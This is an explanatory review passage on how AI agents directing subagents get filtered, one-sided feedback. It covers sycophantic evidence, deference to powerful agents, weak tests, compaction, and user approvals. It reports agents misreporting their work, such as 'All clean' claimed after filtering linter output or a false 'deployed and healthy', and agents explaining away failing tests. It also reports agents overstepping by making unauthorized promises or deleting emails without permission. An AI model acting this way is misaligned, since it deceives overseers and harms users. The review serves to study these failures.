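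### Evidence made to fit a hypothesis

A sycophantic reporter may also produce new examples to fit what the receiver has proposed. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that such evidence raises the receiver's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

Imagine a hundred people who have seen the same scrap of evidence, and who all think hypothesis A is 70% likely and hypothesis B 30% likely. Each names a hypothesis to a chatbot, so about seventy name A and thirty name B. The chatbot replies with an example typical of whichever hypothesis the person named, and the person takes it for an independent observation. Across the group, the examples arrive in exactly the proportions that people with these beliefs would expect, so the average belief doesn't move:

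E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the original evidence, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and E is the average over everything people might say and receive. Each person's belief still changes, however. As the examples accumulate, about seventy people become convinced of A and about thirty of B, whichever hypothesis is true. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the world instead, nearly everyone would eventually have settled on the right hypothesis. This result does not depend on people wanting to be proved right.

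To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 participants that the sequence 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants saw three sequences in all, the last two from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. After each one, they stated a hypothesis and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be correct. The table shows results for four of the five groups.

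| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but left it free to choose the sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

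In the three groups where the researchers controlled the sequences, every sequence fit the true rule. The group whose sequences matched their hypotheses therefore had filtered feedback in the strict sense, because everything they saw was true but none of it would have surprised them. The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect, although nobody had asked it to confirm anything.

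The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Among people who saw sequences that fit their hypotheses, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who saw sequences that broke theirs, and that difference could be chance. Confidence differed by about 30 points between the same two groups, and the gap remained large among people who never found the rule. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find it either, but they were much less likely to believe they had. More of them also dropped out before giving a final rating, though probably not enough to explain a difference that large.

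Random sequences led to twice as many discoveries as sequences designed to contradict people's guesses. Perhaps this is because contradicting one guess doesn't rule out similar wrong guesses. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps".

This was a five-minute puzzle with little at stake. Batista and Griffiths note that people may hold political or social beliefs more firmly, which could make them harder to shift, but that chatbots may also be more careful not to offend on those subjects.

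### What silence is worth

A directing agent experiences a missing objection as silence. Silence has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | no problem) / P(silence | problem)

Suppose a subagent that finds a problem reports it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Its silence is then 10 to 1 evidence that there is no problem. If it reports only half the problems it finds, its silence is 2 to 1 evidence. If it would never report a problem, its silence is no evidence at all. Young and colleagues illustrate this last case with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the sun and is too small for anyone to detect. The lack of evidence against the teapot is no reason to believe in it, because nobody would have such evidence even if the teapot didn't exist.

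In the billing project, the subagent that noticed the missing refund test had no place on its report form to mention it, so the directing agent can't learn anything about untested features from that subagent's silence. The silence of the other thirty-nine adds little, because they filled in the same form. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the form lets anyone mention such gaps. If there is a gap, there is then at least a 50% chance that all forty reports omit it. Forty silences therefore raise the odds that there is no gap by at most a factor of two, and four hundred would have the same limit. An agent that treated each silence as separate evidence would become far too confident that there was no gap.

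Ignoring silence is also a mistake. In the worked example, the reporter passed on an opposing fact when it had no supporting one. If it stayed silent in those rounds, a naive receiver who ignored the silence would reach 99% confidence in the false claim after about eighteen rounds instead of forty.

Silence can even be evidence of bad news. Young and colleagues argue that this depends on what the silent person wants others to believe, how much they know, and how risky it would be for them to lie. In one of their studies, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They did so more strongly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and somewhat more strongly when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal,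 rather than on the street.

The politician had at least heard the question. If nobody asks the subagents about untested features, their silence may mean only that the subject never came up. A direct question would make silence more informative, provided the agent notices when an answer is missing. Language models may be bad at noticing this. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect removed text. The models of the time did poorly, but they did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

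### From human receivers to agents

Chandra and colleagues model human receivers, as do Batista and Griffiths, and neither paper puts an AI agent in the receiver's place. Chandra and colleagues suggest that their approach might also explain why very powerful people can seem detached from reality, but they don't test this. The result applies to a directing agent only if several conditions hold.

For one-sided reports to mislead an agent, it has to treat them as evidence, so that favorable ones make it more confident. Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but favorable reports can still have this effect on them. The agent also has to underestimate how much the reports are filtered, either because it doesn't know about the filter or because it doesn't think to correct for it.

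The selection must also favor what the agent already believes. Subagents could infer the agent's view from its instructions and report accordingly, which would create the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues describe. But a badly designed form always favors "complete", whatever the agent thinks, so it could mislead an agent that began with doubts as easily as one that began confident.

Finally, the agent must have no independent way to find out, or must not use it. But checking helps only if it could turn up something unwelcome. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played rule-discovery games similar to Wason's and chose their own tests. The more of a model's tests fit its current guess, the more likely it was to fail, while errors in the answers it received made almost no difference. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), another study of models on Wason's puzzle, notes that such tests can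 still disprove a guess that is broader than the real rule. In the billing project, though, an agent that reran the existing tests would just see them all pass again. It might discover the problem if it tried to issue a refund.

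## Why subordinate and peer agents raise few objections

AI agents often go along with one another's mistakes, and some do so more when the agent making the mistake has power over them. But in the most direct test so far, agents rarely hid an objection. When they went along with a false claim, it was mostly because they hadn't checked it and so had no objection to raise.

### A false claim from a vice-president

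Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) staged the aftermath of a 47-minute outage in a company's payment system as part of *EAIR*, a set of simulated workplaces for AI agents. The company had caused the outage with an update that cut its database connections from 200 to 20. One agent, the reporter, wrongly blamed an outside vendor. Another agent, the reviewer, had to publish the official finding and could open up to two records first. In the logs, the company's own errors started about two minutes before the vendor's.

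The reporter was a vice-president of engineering who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an engineering intern, or an agent with no title, but it always stated the same false conclusion in the same words. Ten models each played the reviewer in four jobs, such as customer support and report writing. With three runs of each combination, there were 480 runs in total, 120 for each kind of reporter.

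| Reporter in Ma and colleagues | Reviewer also blamed the vendor | Reviewer opened no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power over the reviewer | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Senior lawyer | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Agent with no title | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Intern | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The difference between the vice-president and the intern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003), but the difference between the lawyer and the intern could be.

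The two columns are similar because nearly all the reviewers that blamed the vendor had opened no evidence. Across all four conditions, 42 reviewers opened none, and 37 of them blamed the vendor. Of the 438 that opened some, only two blamed it. Reviewers chose whether to open evidence, so these figures alone don't prove that opening it caused the difference, but it is hard to see what else would have.

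Each reviewer also wrote down a private assessment before and after its investigation. The published finding contradicted the private one in only 3 of the 480 runs, so asking these reviewers for their candid opinion would have produced almost the same answers. By contrast, an engineer who thinks a launch is premature but keeps quiet in the meeting has a doubt that someone could draw out.

The experiment gave reviewers reasons not to open a restricted record. Doing so took 20 of the 30 simulated minutes they had to close the incident and, under the vice-president, added a point to their "career risk". Publishing a correction added two points, and a formal dissent added four, compared with one when the reporter had no power. Coding subagents rarely face such penalties, so the experiment may overstate how much they would defer.

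Reviews for the vice-president were also faster, averaging 36 simulated minutes compared with 43 or 44 for the other reporters, and they missed fewer deadlines. A company that judged its agents by speed would have rated these reviews highest, even though they were the least careful.

### Title or power

The vice-president had both an impressive title and real control over the reviewer. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues ran 48 more episodes in which the reporter was either a vice-president or an engineer, with or without that control.

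Control raised the share of wrong findings by 25 percentage points under either title, from 25% to 50% when the reporter was a vice-president and from 33% to 58% when the reporter was an engineer. Findings were slightly more accurate for the vice-president than for the engineer, so the senior title alone did not increase errors. Control also made reviewers 17 percentage points less likely to open any evidence.

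This follow-up is too small to settle the question. Among 24 matched pairs of runs, control made the finding worse in seven and better in one, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The follow-up also used only three models, two of which the researchers had picked because they did badly in the main study. The 25-point figure is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

The models differed widely. Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed the vendor in 8 of its 12 runs with the vice-president, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 never did. Two of these four are newer versions of models that did blame the vendor, so newer models may make this error less often. But a model with a true error rate of about 20% could still make no errors in twelve runs, and every run concerned the same outage.

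### Status in conversation

Effects are smaller when a superior has only a title. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had one try to change the other's mind. All six models were easier to persuade when the persuader had the higher status, but only by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. With GPT-5, high-status persuaders succeeded 18.2% of the time and low-status ones 15.7%. Agents were also slightly more likely to go along with an unsafe request when it came from a superior.

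Larger models showed less of this bias. The persuasion gap was 6.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 1.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gap also tended to shrink slightly as conversations went on. For a small Qwen model, it fell from 5.9 points at the fifth turn to 5.1 at the fifteenth, while for GPT-5 it barely changed. Fifteen turns is short compared with a day-long software project, so this is weak evidence that deference would wear off.

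Telling GPT-5 to show no authority bias nearly closed the gap between high-status and low-status persuaders, but mainly by making the model almost impossible to persuade. High-status persuaders' success rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and low-status persuaders' from 15.7% to 1.6%. That would be a bad tradeoff for an agent that needs to take good objections seriously.

Job titles may increase a superior agent's stubbornness as much as a subordinate's deference. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, rate the tone of movie reviews, see each other's ratings and decide whether to change their own. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy introduced as a "senior expert and team leader".

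Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials, whatever its title. The stronger model deferred in only 37% of trials when it held the senior title, but about as often as the weaker model when the weaker model held it. In these pairs, ability mattered more than rank, which mainly affected how often the stronger model deferred.

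Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, found something similar in twelve-turn discussions about which of two texts was better. The agents with authoritative roles mostly kept their positions, while the ordinary agents moved towards them. Experts and mentors had more influence than judges and managers, whose authority comes from a formal position. This need not conflict with the outage experiment, where power mattered more than title, because the managers here had a title but no power.

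The authority also influenced the other agent only when it favored one of the two texts, not when it rated them equally. This fits Prendergast's model, which implies that a boss who wants honest estimates should hide their own opinion. A directing agent that writes "the rounding code looks fine, please confirm" is likely to get less disagreement than one that just asks for a check.

### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

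A group can lose an important objection even if nobody in it has any power. Suppose four agents must choose between two payment companies. All four know that company A is cheaper and has better documentation. Only one knows that A can't process refunds in euros, which the business needs. If that agent doesn't mention it, or mentions it once and then drops it, the group chooses A.

Psychologists call this a *hidden-profile task*. According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives a formal version for AI agents. It divides the relevant facts into a shared set, I_s, and an unshared set, which it splits among the agents so that agent i gets its own part, U_i:

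what agent i knows = I_s ∪ U_i

Two checks show whether such a task is fair. Agents that have all the facts should choose correctly at least 80% of the time; otherwise the question is too hard. Before they talk, agents that have only their own facts should be right at most 20% of the time, because a higher score would mean they can often answer without sharing what they know.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted. Each of the company's models played 400 episodes. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

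The low scores are close to or below what guessing would produce. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose the right option in 31% of episodes. The agents worked out the answer when they had all the facts, so the failures arose from how they shared or used information.

The votes can't show whether an agent never mentioned its private fact, which would be a lost objection, or whether the others heard it and discounted it. Anthropic notes that research on people finds both. Anthropic also warns against simply making agents more trusting, because an agent that trusts a lone dissenter more readily may also be easier for a liar to mislead.

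Adding more agents may not help. *Consilience* argues that larger groups and longer discussions don't guarantee better reasoning, and agents that run the same model may also have the same blind spots. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. If forty subagents run one model and the first misses a problem, the rest may well miss it too and so raise no objection.

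A directing agent has one advantage over these groups, which is that it receives all the reports and doesn't have to take a vote. If its subagents pass on what they found, it is in much the same position as Anthropic's single agent with all the facts. But if each subagent sends only a recommendation, the fact about euro refunds can disappear just as it would in a group of equals.

### Whether an agent that gives in still has its first view

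An agent that drops a correct answer may have changed its mind or may only be repeating what the other agents say. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tried to distinguish the two by looking inside the model.

The questions had an unstated middle step. For example, to answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The agent being tested first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

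Just before the second answer, Ni and Zou read the model's internal state with a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the lens translates the activity in a layer into the words the model is closest to producing. Ni and Zou counted how often the unstated step, such as "Spain", appeared among the top 100 of more than 128,000 possible word pieces, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place to get a score. A score of 0 means that the two appeared equally often, and the highest possible score is 1.

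They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from its context.

| Model in Ni and Zou | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score after giving in, visible | Score after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

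All four models still had some trace of the correct middle step while giving the wrong answer when the first answer was hidden, and three of the four clearly had one when it was visible.

Ni and Zou point out, however, that a trace is not a belief, since a model may work out "Spain" automatically whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, whatever it then answers. Somewhat better evidence comes from an exploratory test in which they strengthened the signal for the correct middle step in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated place. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. So at least one model seems to keep a usable version of its original answer after publicly dropping it.

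These findings also weaken one result of the outage experiment. Ma and colleagues measured a reviewer's private view by asking for it in writing, but what a model writes can differ from what its internal state represents. Reviewers that never opened the logs had little to suppress, though, so this probably doesn't change the explanation of why they went along with the vice-president.

The lost objections would be hard to recover even with access to a model's internals. When Ni and Zou let agents debate freely, counting their internal "votes" after the first round of discussion was no more accurate than counting the answers they gave.

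Hiding a model's first answer from it may matter more in practice. Three of the four models gave in more often when they couldn't see their first answer, and Qwen3.5-4B went from rarely giving in to nearly always doing so, although Llama gave in less often. A subagent that loses its earlier notes might abandon a correct objection more easily.

### Where the deference comes from

A common explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people rate highly. If such training were the main cause of deference between agents, models would defer much less before it.

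In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly by itself. They showed the model three arguments for the same wrong answer, supposedly from other models, and counted how often it switched. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with finished versions that had also had preference training. Across four model families and three ways of presenting the arguments, the base model switched at least as often as the finished version in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one, a Qwen base model switched 92% of the time and the finished version 38%.

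Later training therefore seems to reduce this kind of deference more often than it causes it. The study of unequal roles supports this. The persuasion gap between high and low status hardly changed after preference training, rising from 3.4 to 3.8 points in one model and from 2.7 to 2.9 in another.

One possible reason is that base models learn from human writing, where several people who agree are usually right and subordinates usually go along with their bosses. Neither study tests this. These results also don't rule out preference training as a cause of flattery. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured whether models abandon correct answers, and a model could keep its correct answers but still praise poor work.

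In the same experiments, a claim of agreement swayed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than arguments did. Three arguments for a wrong answer, with no names attached, made the model switch on 36% of questions. Adding a sentence saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%.

When four other agents all argued for the wrong answer, the model switched 80% of the time, but when one of the four argued for the right answer, it switched only 13% of the time. A filter that removes the first objection can therefore make agents that read the remaining messages less likely to voice their own.

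The protection was weaker when the arguments appeared in the model's context as its own earlier words. The model then switched 60% of the time when three voices were wrong and one was right. An agent may be especially reluctant to contradict a mistaken consensus that it seems to have already endorsed.

These were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other agents' messages were scripted. Current frontier models may resist far better, as some did in the outage experiment.

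### What to expect from working subagents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from peer agents or from agents playing superior and subordinate in a simulation. Few studies examine subagents doing real work for a directing agent, and those that do suggest that objections can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with deference.

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a manager model gave instructions to a worker model that wrote code. When the worker had to follow the plan strictly and the manager was wrong about how the code was organized, the worker failed without reporting the mistake, and in 8 of 50 tasks it returned no code changes. Given more freedom, it sometimes abandoned the plan or made unrelated changes. The researchers attributed this to training, since the worker had learned to respond helpfully as a single agent but hadn't learned to carry out one part of a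 job and report back.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that some models refused harmful tasks less often as subordinates than when working alone. However, the subordinates saw only a rewritten instruction, which may have hidden the harm.

Agents also settle questions that they should have referred to someone else. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organizations for a working day. On average, the agents passed 93% of checks on technical work but only 70% of those that depended on their relationships with colleagues. They often made decisions or promises that weren't theirs to make. One agent offered an advertiser a new broadcast slot before the sales manager had approved it.

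The subagent in the billing project made the same kind of mistake when it chose its own way of rounding currencies. The directing agent never learned that there was a question, even though the subagent wasn't being meek. More reasoning may not fix this. In Barres and colleagues' tests, it reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%.

The outage experiment gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio of a subagent's agreement. Ma and colleagues tested only a false claim, so suppose that reviewers would always confirm a true one. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is then 60 to 1 for the intern's claim but only 5 to 1 for the vice-president's. For Grok 4.20 Reasoning, the most deferential model, the vice-president's ratio is 1.5 to 1. A directing agent usually has less power than the vice-president did, so the ratio for its claims probably lies between the intern's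 and the vice-president's, though it depends heavily on the model.

Whether the subagent looked at the evidence matters even more. By the same calculation, a confirmation from a reviewer that opened some evidence is worth about 200 to 1, while one from a reviewer that opened none is worth 1.1 to 1. The directing agent in the billing project would do well to find out which subagents opened the relevant files before it counts forty agreeable reports as support.

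## What tool outputs, summaries and user approvals leave out

Besides its subagents' opinions, a directing agent reads test results, status fields, summaries of earlier work and users' approvals. These can leave out bad news even if nobody is being deferential. A test covers only what its writer thought of, a summary has to drop something, and a busy user may click "approve" without reading.

### What a passing test shows

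When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to the software that started it. By convention, zero means success, but the program may have failed in a way it wasn't built to detect. For example, a script that moves customer records into a new billing system could return zero after copying an empty file.

A passing test also gives evidence only about the cases it covers. Agents often write the tests for their own code, so an agent that has misunderstood the task may put the same mistake in both.

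*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests reveal. Ten coding agents each worked on 73 software features in stages, extending their own earlier code each time. They could run any tests they liked. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behavior and did not show the agents the results.

The last test the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures give a passing test a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence that the code will pass the hidden tests.

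Passing tests were most misleading when the previous stage had failed. In those cases, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing test met the hidden tests, mainly because only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failure succeeded. An agent that knew about the earlier failure could have allowed for this, but in 94.9% of such stages the agent never noticed the failure.

The strict hidden tests made the agents look worse than they might in ordinary work. One missed case could fail a whole stage, and in 18% of the failures the hidden tests didn't compile, often because the agent had left out a name the tests relied on. Still, the agents usually had enough information. The researchers examined 60 failed stages in which the agent's own tests had covered every requirement and passed. In 34 of them, the written specification explicitly stated the first thing the code got wrong.

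Agents don't seem to write especially weak tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that about 14% of the assertions in agents' tests were weak, compared with 12% in people's. A weak assertion might check that a value exists, but not that it is correct. The larger problem may be that a well-made test can check for the wrong answer.

Agents also tended to explain away bad results. In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed. It checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. But if a subagent explains away a failure and then reports the task complete, the directing agent has no chance to question the explanation.

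### Reports that go beyond the evidence

Agents also overstate what their checks showed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records didn't support.

In one session, an agent filtered its own feedback, apparently without meaning to. It ran a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". That left a line with the number of files checked and "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

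Other reports relied on results that were complete but had little to do with the claim. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it had to work with, then told the user that the plug-in should start normally. The plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. A directing agent that received only these reports would have no reason to doubt them.

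This doesn't mean that agents always cheat. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that would look like finished work. In 12 runs, most set-ups never both took the shortcut and reported the job done. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an agent can do honest work and still claim too much for it. Real sessions are also longer and messier, which makes mistakes about what a result applies to more likely.

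### How a tentative remark became an approval

Ma and colleagues, who ran the outage experiment, also followed a tentative remark through a chain of AI agents. In a meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked the committee. One agent summarizes the meeting transcript. Other agents use the summary to update a customer database, update a sales forecast and draft an email. A sales agent then decides whether to send the email. None of these later agents sees the transcript. Ten models each ran the chain 15 times, making 150 runs.

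Of the 146 first summaries assessed, 137 (93.8%) dropped the manager's hedge, but only three misstated whether anyone had made a decision. That second error most often first appeared in the customer database, in 41 runs. The database's status field had four options, and none could show that one manager liked the idea but the committee hadn't seen it. Its notes field held only 200 characters.

In 50 runs, the database and the summary disagreed by the time an agent had to combine the records. The agent never just pointed out the contradiction without choosing a version. It chose the version closer to an approval in 41 of those runs and the more cautious version in nine.

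The status went wrong at some point in 96 runs, and in 60 of these a later agent stopped the error before it reached the customer. The sales agent stopped 35 of those errors when deciding whether to send the email. Even so, 38 of the 150 runs (25.3%) ended with an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The sales agent sent an email in only 100 runs, so 38% of the emails sent were wrong.

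A more detailed form didn't help here. When the database had extra fields about the approver, 12 of 30 runs ended with a wrong email, compared with 9 of 30 with the ordinary form. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers suspect that agents took completed approval fields to mean that someone had done the review. Telling agents to prefer the less committal version when records disagreed looked more promising, with five wrong emails in 30 runs and no fall in the number of emails sent.

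The agents in this chain had no powerful superior to please, but they still lost the doubt when they shortened a message and fit it into a form. They also usually settled disagreements in favor of the more definite version. The subagent could have clearly stated that it was unsure about rounding currencies, and the directing agent might still have received only "complete".

### Several reports from one source

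Summaries can also hide where a claim came from. Suppose a company's procurement, product and finance departments each file a favorable review of a supplier, but all three relied on the same dashboard. Ma and colleagues give a similar example of *false corroboration*, which means counting several reports from one source as independent support. They define this risk but don't test it.

If the three reviews were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If the second and third only repeat the dashboard, the combined ratio stays at 3.

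*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict test of independence, which traces each report back to its original sources. Two reports, u and v, are independent only if each has at least one acceptable source and they have none in common:

Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Here Roots(u) is the set of original sources behind report u, and ∅ is the empty set. Rewording a report doesn't make it new evidence under this test. The test is deliberately cautious, so it can reject two reports that share one source even when they also contain some separate evidence.

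Agreement between reports isn't enough to show that they are accurate. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that reports may match because each reflects the facts or because one derives from another. A system that rewards agreement without checking the reason for it may therefore reward copying.

Some models count copies as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, repeated in different numbers of news reports. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims with three reports than with one, although acceptance didn't rise steadily beyond three. They also ignored a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of the same story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the note, but because the researchers supplied it, the experiment doesn't show that a model could work out for itself which reports were copies.

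Adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a single feed of information accepted a rumor more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answer.

### What compaction drops

An agent that works long enough also has to rely on compacted summaries of its own history. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that compaction had led an agent to delete her emails without permission.

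Yue had asked the agent, which ran on OpenClaw software, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). She was less sure why it then acted, since she had already removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find.

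The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same explanation, but all three accounts rely on what Yue reported, so they amount to one source.

An experiment based on the incident provides better evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent review an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the agent received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize deletions. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 afterwards.

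The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the instruction, and in two of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much, but not all, of the change in behavior.

That experiment used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In wider tests with several models and methods, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the instructions that limited how an agent should do its task. Shorter histories fared much better, with about 90% of instructions surviving in one set of 10,000-token conversations. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

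In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models and also found that summaries lost instructions. Their agents had to rebuild a program while following three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and the tenth left out about two. In summaries of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work or what not to touch disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

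These losses can be hard to notice, because the agent may still do its main task well. Compacting more often made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest contexts. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but can't recover a rule that existed only in its context.

A subagent's doubts may be lost in a similar way. The code and the passing tests remain on disk, but a warning that nobody tested refunds may exist only in a message. These studies measured lost instructions, though. The best evidence that doubts disappear too is still the discount experiment, in which the first summary nearly always dropped the hedge.

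### What a user's approval is worth

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean people are careless. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, the company had a research firm run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

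The study's testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. The fall over the session looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

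These figures make it possible to estimate what an agent can learn from an approval. Assume that users approve 98% of safe commands. The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones overall, and about 95% late in a session. The likelihood ratios for the claim that a command is safe are then:

approval: 0.98 / 0.864 ≈ 1.13

approval late in a session: 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03

refusal: 0.02 / 0.136 ≈ 0.15

If the odds that a command is safe start at 99 to 1, an approval raises them to about 112 to 1, while a refusal lowers them to about 15 to 1. The command is still probably safe after a refusal, but the agent learns far more from a refusal than from an approval.

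The strength of a refusal as evidence depends heavily on the assumption that users approve 98% of safe commands. If they approve 97%, a refusal cuts the odds that a command is safe by a factor of only about 4.5, while an approval still raises them by a factor of about 1.12.

Repeated approvals may add very little. The manager in the billing project approves the work about once an hour, perhaps ten times a day. If the manager were as attentive as the testers and checked the whole plan afresh each time, ten approvals would together be worth about 3.5 to 1. But suppose instead that 86.4% of the testers approved everything and the rest caught every danger. A manager who approves everything is as likely to approve a dangerous plan ten times as once. A dangerous plan would then have at least an 86.4% chance of getting all ten approvals, so together they couldn't be worth more than 1/0.864, or 1.16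 to 1. Real users are probably somewhere between these two cases, because one person's attention also varies from hour to hour.

An approval may also cover less than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early test in which the automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session, such as the approval of a similar action, as permission. A directing agent could make the same mistake by taking the manager's approval of a test run as approval to move the customers.

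An ordinary approval isn't flattery. A user who lets an agent list the files in a folder is right to do so if the command is safe, and the approval becomes misleading only if the agent later counts it as a favorable opinion of the project. Agents may now receive fewer of these approvals, because new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default since August 14, 2026. When the check blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way.

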